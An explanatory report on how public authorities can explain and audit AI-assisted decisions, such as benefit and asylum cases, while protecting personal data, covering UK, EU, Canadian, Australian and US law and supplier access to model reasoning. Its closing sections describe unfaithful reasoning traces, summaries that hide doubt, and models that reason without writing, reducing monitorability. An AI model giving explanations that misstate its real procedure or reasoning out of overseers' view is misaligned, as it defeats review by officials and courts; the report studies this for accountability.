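# Explaining and auditing AI decisions in government without exposing personal data

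## What has to be explained when a government decides with AI?

Public authorities in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) when they decide individual cases, such as whether a family receives a benefit, a traveller gets a visa or an asylum claim succeeds, and which tax returns to inspect. The government still has to explain each decision. People may want to appeal unfavourable decisions, and a court, an auditor or an ombudsman may review a case years later. The material needed to explain a decision is full of personal information, often about people who never applied for anything. The explanations that AI systems generate also do not always match what produced the result.

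### Scoring models and language models

A scoring model turns a fixed list of facts about a person into a number or a class. Developers train it on past cases with known outcomes, and it applies the patterns it found there to new cases. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used one since around 2022, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel, on requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. In its public description of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP reports that high-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. To guard against bias, DWP mixes in requests from a control group and does not tell the employee the score or that a model made the referral. This is sensible, but it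 means the employee cannot tell the claimant that a model picked out the case.

Developers train a language model on very large collections of writing to predict what comes next, and it can then summarise a file, answer questions about a policy or draft a recommendation. The Home Office, which decides British asylum claims, has two such tools, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One summarises the transcripts of asylum interviews, and the other, a search tool, answers caseworkers' questions about country policy documents. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a critical briefing from the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, date the full rollout of the search tool to July 2025 and of the summary tool to April 2026. They point out that both tools generate new text instead of retrieving existing text, so they can omit a fact that matters to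 the claim. An analyst can compare a fraud score with what later turned out to be true, but only someone who goes back to the transcript will notice that a sentence is missing from a summary.

A decision is automated if no person plays a meaningful part in it, and assisted if a person weighs the system's output along with other information and then decides. The difference matters because data protection law requires extra safeguards for automated decisions with serious effects. The current British version of these rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

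A person's signature alone does not determine whether a decision counts as automated. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set out its tests in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person must be involved before the decision takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant facts. Occasional spot checks do not count because they leave some cases unchecked.

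The Home Office classes its summary tool as assisting decisions, not making them. In the written answer *Asylum*, the minister Alex Norris (2026) told Parliament that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence themselves. DWP likewise states that its advances model makes no decisions, and a person does decide flagged requests. But DWP also compares payment times for flagged requests with those for requests it approves automatically, so a person evidently decides some requests in the process but not others. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular decision was automated than whether a tool is automated.

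### An invented case

The following case is invented, and so are the council and its software. A woman on a low wage claims housing benefit, a payment towards her rent. Her file holds three things besides the claim form:

- her payslips for the past six months;
- a hospital consultant's letter about her former partner, which she sent in to prove that he had moved out to live nearer the clinic, and which names his illness;
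- the note of a telephone call from a neighbour, who told the council that the former partner's car is outside the building most nights.

The council's model scores the claim 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and any claim above 0.70 goes to review. A language model then reads the file, writes a one-page summary and recommends refusal, on the grounds that the couple still live together and his income takes the household over the limit. An official reads the summary, looks through part of the file and signs. The council tells the claimant by letter that it does not accept that she lives alone.

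Parts of this have real counterparts. DWP already scores housing benefit claims for risk, in a programme that Counsel identifies as the Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative. The language model's recommendation goes further than the Home Office tools, which summarise and search. The ICO lists the refusal of housing support among decisions with a legal effect, so if the official's review were a formality, the council would have made an automated decision that triggers the extra safeguards.

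### Who needs an explanation, and for what

The claimant needs an explanation to contest the refusal. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* says that someone who knows the reasoning behind a decision can judge whether it is flawed and build a coherent argument against it. If they find the reasoning sound, they can use it to change their circumstances and apply again. The woman in the invented case needs to know that the council believes her former partner still lives with her, and what it bases that belief on. She could then send his new tenancy agreement, or explain that he parks there when he visits their children.

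A description of the software would help her much less. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2025) criticise current methods for concentrating on how a system works, when the people it affects need a justification of the outcome. She could be told, accurately, that her score was 0.81 and that irregular earnings raised it, and still not know why the council was entitled to refuse.

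The accountable official is the person or office that legally makes the decision and must answer for it. Here that is the official who signs and the council they act for. The official needs an explanation before the claimant does, while the claim can still be approved. They need to know whether the summary left out the consultant's statement that the man had moved, and whether the recommendation rests on the letter, the neighbour's call, or a date that the model misread. Otherwise, they are signing without being able to check the recommendation. In the consultation draft *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), ICO and The Alan Turing Institute took the view that people should not lose accountability because a system helped with the decision, and that where they would have expected an explanation from a human decision-maker, they should expect one from whoever is accountable for the system.

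Auditors and courts need to check decisions after they are made, without taking the authority's word for what happened. For this they need the decision record, which is everything the authority stored about one decision: the inputs, the model versions, their outputs, what the official did and the reasons the official gave. A court will usually want the record for one case, while an auditor may want the records for ten thousand, for instance to find out whether anonymous tips raise scores more in some districts than in others, which no single refusal letter could reveal.

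In *The Inscrutable Code?*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) find that automated government in Britain receives too little public scrutiny both before and after a system goes into use, although Parliament and the courts are responsible for scrutinising government. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) argues that an explanation in a benefits system is a legal instrument, and that its designers should start from the review or appeal it has to support, not from whether a reader finds the model easier to understand.

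One document is unlikely to serve all of these people. The auditor needs logs that are too detailed for the claimant, who needs a letter she can follow.

### Three things that people call "the explanation"

The council's letter is a statement of reasons, in which the authority tells the person affected which facts and rules its decision rests on. The statement is a claim about the case and need not mention software. Testing it means checking whether the facts are true and whether the rules support the result. If the man does live in the flat and his income is too high, the letter gives good grounds for refusal, whatever happened inside the models.

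A post-hoc explanation is a statement about a model, produced after the output exists, either with a separate method or by asking the model to explain itself. The most common type for scoring models is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output. The best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. Suppose the average claim at the invented council scores 0.20, and this claim scores 0.61 more. A feature attribution might assign 0.35 of that difference to the neighbour's call, 0.16 to irregular earnings and 0.10 to a recent change in the household. A counterfactual explanation instead states what would have had to be different for the result to change. For instance, it might state that the score would have stayed below 0.70 with no tip on file. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, notes a weakness of post-hoc methods. Because SHAP and LIME start from a prediction that is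 already fixed, the justification they produce may not reflect the mechanism behind that prediction.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before giving its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to find that it is 13 cm, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm. In its trace for the housing case, a model might note the new address in the consultant's letter, weigh it against the neighbour's report of the car, and conclude that the couple probably still live together.

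A trace differs from a post-hoc explanation because the model generates it before the answer. The model generates the trace *t* from the input *x*, then the answer *y* from both, which *CRAFT* writes as p(*t*, *y* | *x*) = p(*t* | *x*) · p(*y* | *x*, *t*). The trace can therefore influence the answer, which text written afterwards cannot do. The formula does not guarantee this influence, because the answer also depends directly on *x*, and the model may use something from the file that never appears in the trace. Barez and colleagues show this with the same triangle. If the question includes the false sum "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace or explanation reflects what actually produced the output.

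An official may see a summary or a separate explanation on screen instead of the model's raw reasoning trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the computation inside the model, the raw trace, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation in the user interface. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. For example, a summary may omit hedges and reversals that would have helped a reader see that the model's answer was shaky.

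Officials can easily confuse these explanations, because each can be a fluent paragraph about the same refusal. If an official pastes the language model's paragraph into the letter, it becomes the council's statement of reasons, which the council must defend. Pasting it in does not make it a true account of why the model recommended refusal or why the official agreed. The claimant may then spend her appeal rebutting a reason that played no part in the decision, while the actual reason stays in the file unchallenged.

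### Whose data the record holds

Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute count predictions and inferences about individuals as personal data too, so the score of 0.81 is personal data about the claimant, and the model's inference that the couple live together is personal data about both of them. The law gives stricter protection to special category data, which includes the consultant's letter. This category covers health, racial or ethnic origin, religious and philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone.

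It is also third-party data, which is personal data about someone other than the person whose case the authority is deciding. The claimant had a good reason to send the letter, but her former partner may not know that the council has it. The neighbour is a third party too, and removing their name from the call note might protect them very little, since only a few flats may overlook the parking spaces.

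In these cases, explaining and auditing a decision conflicts with protecting personal data. If the council stores the whole input to the language model, the raw trace, the summary and the official's notes, a reviewer can find where something went wrong. But that record holds the man's diagnosis in perhaps four places, and more people have a reason to open it. If the council keeps only the score and the letter, the diagnosis stays in the original file, but nobody can tell afterwards whether the summary misreported the consultant. Similarly, the claimant can hardly answer the neighbour's allegation without learning what it was, and from that she may well guess who made it.

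ICO's *Benefits and risks* acknowledges that explaining the reasoning, fairness or input data behind a decision can disclose information about other people, either because the input concerned several people or because the explanation compares the person with similar cases. ICO leaves each organisation to assess this risk, choose a safe level of detail and document its choice. It separately discusses another reason for secrecy, the concern that people who know too much about a fraud model will learn to game it. DWP withholds the architecture and version of its advances model, along with much else, under the law enforcement section of the Freedom of Information Act. This protects the fraud control rather than any claimant's privacy. An authority that withholds information on privacy grounds should be able to identify whose privacy it is protecting.

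Another DWP tool shows how protecting privacy can make AI decisions harder to audit. The department's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* uses a language model to sort about 25,000 letters a day and flag writers who may need urgent help, for example because of domestic abuse or a risk of suicide. DWP redacts personal data from each letter before the model processes it, and the daily report contains only a theme and a document number, which staff can use to retrieve the original scan. DWP also deletes the data it used for the classification. A reviewer can therefore compare a label with the original letter, but apparently not with the redacted text that the model received. To check whether the redaction removed a phrase that mattered to the classification, the reviewer would have to run the redaction again.

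## What does the law require an authority to explain and record?

The fullest court ruling on how an organisation must explain an automated decision concerns a mobile phone contract. It interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which Britain copied into its own law when it left the Union and has since amended. The same provisions apply to credit agencies and benefits offices, so the ruling matters to governments too.

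Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still take such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and lays down suitable safeguards. A public authority will usually need such a law. The article sets minimum safeguards, including human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, but only for decisions based on contract or consent. For decisions that a law authorises, the safeguards depend on that law, although under recital 71, an explanatory passage in the regulation, the same protections should apply "in any case".

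Article 15(1)(h) lets a person subject to such a decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and an explanation of the decision's significance and likely consequences. Under Article 15(4), the right to a copy of one's own data must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others, including other people in the file.

### When a score is itself a decision

All of this depends on the decision being automated, but often a person makes the decision after receiving a score. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the weightings secret and argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated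 decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, since the lender did not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have owed an explanation.

*SCHUFA* involved two separate organisations, but a natural inference is that the same reasoning applies within a single authority. If officials at a benefits office almost never departed from a model's recommendation, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but do not have to follow it.

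### The €10 phone contract

In the later case, an Austrian mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer, CK, because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. The credit agency that carried out the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, gave CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting" in it. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts that the Vienna court hearing her case saw clear signs that this was untrue. The information she received showed very good credit standing, but the profiling that the operator relied on had classed her as unable to pay €10 a month, so the explanation she was given apparently described a different calculation.

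It took her years to get that far. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to disclose meaningful information, and the company appealed, citing a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court found that it had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, then declined to do so on the ground that the company had already told CK enough, even though it had added nothing since the ruling. CK sued again, and this time the court had to determine exactly what the company must hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed as a minimum:

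- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the company gave her on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for instance the ages that count alike.

CK could have used these to recalculate her score, but not to confirm that the company had really used that formula. So the expert also wanted a list of other people's scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before hers and the six months after. The Vienna court thought that without such a check the right to an explanation would be worthless, because any company could supply false information. But it also recognized that the check conflicted with other people's data protection rights, so it asked the Court of Justice whether a regulator or a court could examine the list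 instead of CK.

### What the explanation must contain

The Court held that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and it must let her understand which of her personal data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used those data. This wording is slightly stronger, but the press release is not binding.

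Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this test, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court derived the standard from the explanation's purpose, which is to help people exercise their right to give their view on an automated decision and to contest it. They can hardly do so without understanding the reasons. For a credit profile, the Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. In the invented housing case, a counterfactual explanation of this kind about the neighbour's call would show the claimant what to contest.

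The words "actually applied" matter most for AI systems. An explanation may be short and leave out the mathematics, but it must describe the procedure that ran. The Court told the company to explain how the real profiling reached its result and why that result differed from the one it had given CK. It did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, and it did not give CK a means of checking the explanation herself. She can check her own input data under a different part of Article 15, but in practice only a regulator or a court can see the rest of the evidence needed to check whether the account of the method is true.

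Under the judgment, the complexity of a system also does not relieve anyone of the duty to explain it. Peter Douglas, a bioethicist, argues in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR and AI Act* (2025) that post-hoc explanations of complex models are only approximations, so the right to an explanation is feasible only where a model is simple enough to interpret. This seems too strong for the kind of statement the Court suggested, because the council can rerun its scoring model without the neighbour's call and see what score comes out, however complex the model is. The argument has more force against an explanation presented as a language model's reasons for recommending refusal.

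### Who decides what to hide

The Court applied one rule to both other people's data and trade secrets. If an organisation believes the required information contains either, it must give the disputed material to the competent supervisory authority or court. That body weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see, which can be all or part of the material. Staff at data protection authorities are bound by professional secrecy. Wherever possible, the organisation should communicate the data in a way that does not infringe anyone else's rights, but the outcome should not be that the person receives no information.

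Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because the competing interests must be weighed case by case, and a national legislature cannot fix the result in advance. The ruling does not settle how much a government may conceal about a fraud model. Article 23 of the GDPR separately allows legislatures to restrict access for purposes such as preventing crime or protecting tax and social security interests, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

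The rule works well for a single determined litigant like CK, but it is less clear how it would work for a benefits office that keeps informants' names out of thousands of letters a year. The ruling has no exception for routine cases, so read literally, it would require the office to send each of those redactions to the regulator. More probably, the office will send the material only when somebody complains, and most claimants will have to accept the office's own judgment. A later section discusses the technical side of how a court might check such a record without releasing it.

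The GDPR could still change, because the European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of EU digital law. The digital rights organisation EDRi, in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), reported that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop that change. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position is not law, so for now Articles 15 and 22 stand as the Court interpreted them.

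### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right excludes decisions in which a person plays a meaningful part, which is how most authorities describe their use of AI. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by how much risk they pose, covers some of these decisions. *Article 86* of the Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, applies when a deployer (the organisation using a system) takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. It does not require the decision to be based solely on that output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

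This requires a public authority to describe more than the model. The "main elements of the decision" are close to what a statement of reasons contains, but such a statement usually leaves out the system's role. If the invented council were in Ireland, it might have to tell the claimant why it believes she does not live alone, and also that a model picked out her claim, that a language model summarised her file and recommended refusal, and that an official relied on the summary.

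But the right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes those that evaluate eligibility for public benefits and those that help examine asylum and visa applications. The annex does not list systems that choose which tax returns to inspect. Article 6(3) also exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task for an assessment. This exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. A supplier might well argue that a tool for summarising interviews is preparatory, but that argument is weak where officials rely on the summary instead of the transcript.

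Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions to it. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, the right may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR right and applies only to high-risk systems. That criticism is fair for fully automated decisions, but the GDPR right does not apply to decisions that AI only assists. For those, Article 86 may be the only explanation right in EU legislation that specifically covers the AI system.

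### Logs, and the dates that moved

Article 12 of the AI Act also requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the same duty for the deployer. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

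Such a log is not necessarily a decision record. Article 12 does not list the fields that a benefits system must log, and a file that shows when the model ran and which version was used would not explain why the official agreed with the model.

None of these logging duties applies yet to the systems that matter here. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules that classify high-risk systems, set requirements for them and bind their providers and deployers will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The legislators blamed delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that will supervise compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing with updates to October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed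 deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one of the harmonised standards had appeared by October 2026.

Systems already in use have even longer to comply. If a high-risk system enters service before December 2027, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A ministry that introduces a scoring model in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for almost three years without being subject to the logging duties.

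Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation does not change that date. However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A claimant who invoked it today could argue that her right is in force and that Annex III lists benefit systems. The authority could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet, and that the grace period for older systems covers the whole Act. The authority probably has the stronger argument, but no court has decided the question.

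### The British safeguards and the gap beside them

The AI Act does not apply in Britain, where the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have had more freedom to make significant decisions by purely automated means, as long as they provide the safeguards in the new Article 22C. They must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based even partly on special category data. The invented council would have to meet those conditions if it used the consultant's letter in an automated refusal.

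Article 22C's safeguards apply only where no person is meaningfully involved in the decision. An authority that gives its officials a real role therefore does not have to provide them, even if a model chose the claimant's case and drafted the refusal. This makes some sense, because the main protection the safeguards are meant to secure is an official who really considers the evidence. But the claimant cannot see how carefully the official read the file, and if the authority tells her nothing about its software, she does not know she has a reason to ask.

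Other laws cover part of the gap. She can request her personal data, which includes the score. The Housing Benefit Regulations 2006 let her ask for a written statement of reasons within a month of the decision. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but courts often require them where fairness demands it. Under the *Tameside* case, officials must also make reasonable inquiries before deciding. But none of these rules requires the council to describe what part an AI system played in an assisted decision.

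The ICO lets each organisation decide how much detail to give when an explanation could reveal other people's data, but expects it to assess that risk in a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. The ICO also says that organisations that limit an explanation to prevent gaming should start from openness and justify each restriction. This guidance predates Article 22C, but the new safeguards don't make it obsolete.

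The Data Protection Act 2018 adds that an organisation answering an access request need not disclose information that identifies another individual unless that individual consents or it is reasonable to disclose it without consent. This expressly covers information that identifies someone as its source, such as the neighbour who telephoned the council. The council could withhold the neighbour's name and probably the details that would reveal it. Withholding the allegation itself would be much harder to justify, because it is information about the claimant and the reason she lost her benefit.

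### Canada, Australia and the United States

In Canada's federal government, the duty to explain also covers assisted decisions. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Treasury Board policy that dates from 2019, applies to any technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgment. Departments rate each system at one of four impact levels and publish the assessment. At all but the lowest level, they must provide a meaningful explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service. The explanation must cover the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output, and a justification that includes the principal factors behind the decision. This is better for a refused claimant than anything in Article 22C. The directive's weakness is that it is an instruction to departments and does not itself give claimants a right to sue.

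Australia's new duty also covers programs that assist with decisions, but it requires only a general description, not an explanation of each decision. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act 1988 require government agencies and many companies to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies where a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must set out the kinds of information and decisions involved. A claimant could learn from it that an agency uses software in benefit decisions, but she would have to use general administrative law to seek the reasons for her own refusal.

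In the United States, much of the relevant law comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which bars the government from taking away property, including benefits to which a person is legally entitled, without a fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice of its reasons and a hearing before it stops their payments. Courts have since applied the same principle to software. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking cuts that the state had not adequately explained. A year later, the trial court found the formula so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), another appeals court let people in Michigan pursue due-process claims over an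 automated system that had determined they committed unemployment benefit fraud.

In these cases, the judges asked whether the person could understand and challenge the loss, and in Idaho they also asked whether the method was sound. The rulings did not depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved, so due process is broader than Article 22C in that respect. But a court will examine the formula only after somebody has lost a benefit, found a lawyer and obtained the formula through litigation.

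### Keeping the record and deleting it

Each of these systems needs evidence of what happened, and in Europe and Britain that evidence is subject to the rules on personal data. Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. It also makes them responsible for demonstrating that they comply. Keeping everything would probably break the limit on storage, but an authority that deletes everything promptly may be unable to prove that it treated anyone lawfully.

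The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but this is subject to data protection law, and the amended Article 2(7) confirms that the GDPR continues to apply, with narrow exceptions. The GDPR allows an authority to keep personal data for as long as its purpose requires, and explaining a decision to a court is a legitimate purpose. How long to keep the logs therefore still depends on the authority's own reasons for keeping them. Six months is also short. In Britain, a claimant normally has one month to appeal a housing benefit decision, but a late appeal can be accepted up to 13 months after the decision. A council that kept its logs for only the European minimum could have lost the model's output by the time a tribunal asked for it.

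An authority can refuse some requests to erase personal data. Suppose the claimant's former partner learns that the council has his diagnosis and asks it to delete the letter. Under Article 17, the council can refuse as far as it needs the data to meet a legal obligation, carry out an official task or deal with legal claims. Under Article 18, the claimant can require the council to preserve her own data if the council no longer needs it but she needs it for a legal claim. She can only do this if she learns about the data in time, which is another reason to tell people early that a system was involved.

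The exceptions in Article 17 justify keeping only what is necessary. The council can easily show that it needs the consultant's letter, because the refusal rests partly on it, but it is harder to justify also keeping the diagnosis in the language model's stored input, reasoning trace and summary. If the dispute is over whether the summary misreported the letter, the council needs at least the summary and the original. If nobody ever disputes the decision, the council needed none of the extra copies. A larger record also gives more people a claim to see what is in it. The former partner, for example, can make his own access request, which would cover the model's inference that he lives with the claimant.

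Auditing for discrimination creates the same conflict on a larger scale. To find out whether a model scores one ethnic group higher than another, an auditor usually needs to know people's ethnicity, which is special category data that the authority may have had no other reason to hold. The EU's amending regulation adds Article 4a to the AI Act. This article permits providers and deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must control and document access, apply measures such as pseudonymisation, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

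That sequence suits an internal check better than an external one. Once the authority has corrected the bias and deleted the data, an outside auditor who doubts the result cannot repeat the test on the same people. The amended Article 77 gives bodies that enforce fundamental rights access to documentation created or maintained under the Act, through the market surveillance authority that supervises the system. These bodies may still receive a report of the test without the data needed to verify it, much as CK received an explanation without the scores she needed to check it.

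## What can be recorded of an AI system's reasoning?

An authority has to keep evidence of the procedure it actually applied in order to explain it. This is fairly easy for a scoring model. If the invented council keeps the claimant's data and a copy of the model, it can repeat the calculation years later and get 0.81 again. Keeping evidence is harder for a language model, because the model usually runs on a supplier's computers and the supplier decides how much of the model's reasoning customers may see.

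### Four levels of access

The first of Li and colleagues' four levels is the internal computation, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. Researchers can test what these numbers encode and alter some of them to see whether the answer changes. This requires specialists and access to the model's internals, and produces nothing a benefits official could read.

The raw reasoning trace is readable, but it leaves out most of the system's computation. A later section discusses how accurate the trace is.

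A trace summary loses more, and Li and colleagues warn that it may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was or include claims that nothing in the trace supports. In the raw trace for the housing case, the system might go back and forth between the new address in the consultant's letter and the neighbour's report of the car, describe the evidence as thin, and then settle on refusal. The summary might be "Reviewed the evidence on household composition and found that the couple live together." An official might telephone the claimant before deciding if they had read the trace, but would probably sign the refusal if they had read only the summary.

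The designers of the user-facing explanation may have aimed for clarity, compliance with policy or persuasiveness more than for accuracy about the reasoning.

Li and colleagues experimented only with internal computation and raw traces. Their argument about what summaries and on-screen explanations lose is plausible, but they did not test it, so it can't be cited as a rate of error.

### What the leading suppliers hand over

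On standard terms, government customers of the leading commercial models get at most a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, never returns the raw reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a separate model writes the summary, and the newest Claude models omit the summary unless the customer requests it. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and supplies a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes much the same arrangement for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and warns developers that the summary will sometimes be empty.

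Authorities can easily mistake a summary of an AI system's reasoning for the full reasoning. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says at the top that customers can view the "full thinking process" in its Agent Studio tool, but further down it describes the text shown in that tool as summarised. An authority that relied on the first statement could wrongly label summaries as "full trace" in its records for years.

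Buying a model through a cloud company does not seem to give access to its full reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), part of the draft documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists summarised output for the Claude 4 models, with the full reasoning encrypted.

The suppliers do send customers the full reasoning, but in encrypted form. Customers cannot read it, but they can send it back so that the model can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that these encrypted blocks can contain private information that nobody will see by inspecting a transcript. If the council stored them, it might be holding the former partner's diagnosis in a form that it could not search, redact or show him.

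Redacting the rest of the file can also prevent the model from using the encrypted reasoning. If the council removes the diagnosis from an earlier message and sends the conversation back to Claude Fable 5.2, the request fails unless the council agrees to drop the encrypted reasoning. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI also discards reasoning if the customer has edited the text before it. An authority therefore gains little by archiving the encrypted blocks unless its supplier has agreed in advance to decrypt them for a court.

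Suppliers have commercial and safety reasons for this secrecy. Anthropic says that rivals use traces to train copies of its models, a practice called distillation, and that these copies can lack the original's safeguards. Davies and Bearman, two AI policy researchers, add that a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Their paper, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), recommends that developers give raw traces to qualified outsiders, including governments. Several developers have already shared raw traces with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a pilot risk assessment. Such access would help a government judge a model before buying it, but it would not put a trace in a particular claimant's file.

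An authority that wants readable traces can try to negotiate for them. An older Anthropic page, *extended thinking*, told customers who "in rare cases" needed the full output of Claude 4 models to contact the sales team. Otherwise, the authority can use its own computers to run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download. OpenAI publishes such models under the name gpt-oss, and its guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software can return their raw traces, which OpenAI does not offer for the models it hosts. Running a model in-house also keeps the case files there, but the authority then needs the hardware and staff to do so, and it must protect a raw trace full of personal data.

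If the council stores only the summary, it cannot later tell whether the model overlooked the new address or the summary failed to mention it. The council could fix the first fault by changing the model or its instructions. In the second case, the recommendation would be sound but poorly explained. The council would also be relying on a second model to write the summaries, and it may not know which version was used.

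Some systems produce no reasoning trace. The Home Office's two asylum tools run on GPT-4o, an older model that answers without a separate reasoning stage. Unless the department's instructions ask the model to write out its reasoning, there is no reasoning to store between the transcript and the summary.

### When a model reasons without writing

Even a raw trace may record less than it used to. An ordinary language model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If a problem needs more steps than one pass allows, the model has to write out intermediate results and use them in later passes. This is why traces have been informative about how models work through hard problems.

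OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and press reports suggested that it uses a "looped transformer", which runs its working through the same layers several times before writing the next token. Such a model still writes a trace, but it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. But in its safety documentation for the model, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that someone reading the trace is less able to detect problems in the model's behaviour. It also reported that the range of tasks the model can complete with no written reasoning "is greatly expanded".

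Google DeepMind also said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, although the company still found its reasoning trace legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. No developer has confirmed that a leading model reasons entirely without text.

In the housing case, a model of this kind might decide whether the couple live together before it writes anything. Its trace could then consist of two accurate lines, one noting that it had checked the household and the other that the joint income exceeds the limit. The trace would omit how the model weighed the letter against the car, which is the only point in dispute. A reviewer could not tell from the short trace whether the case was easy or the model had done the hard part without writing it down. Counting tokens would not help, because the count covers only what the model wrote.

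Traces can also become harder to read. When OpenAI published excerpts from its agents' traces in an incident report, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside them. If an authority has to translate a trace before an official can use it, the official is again working from a summary.

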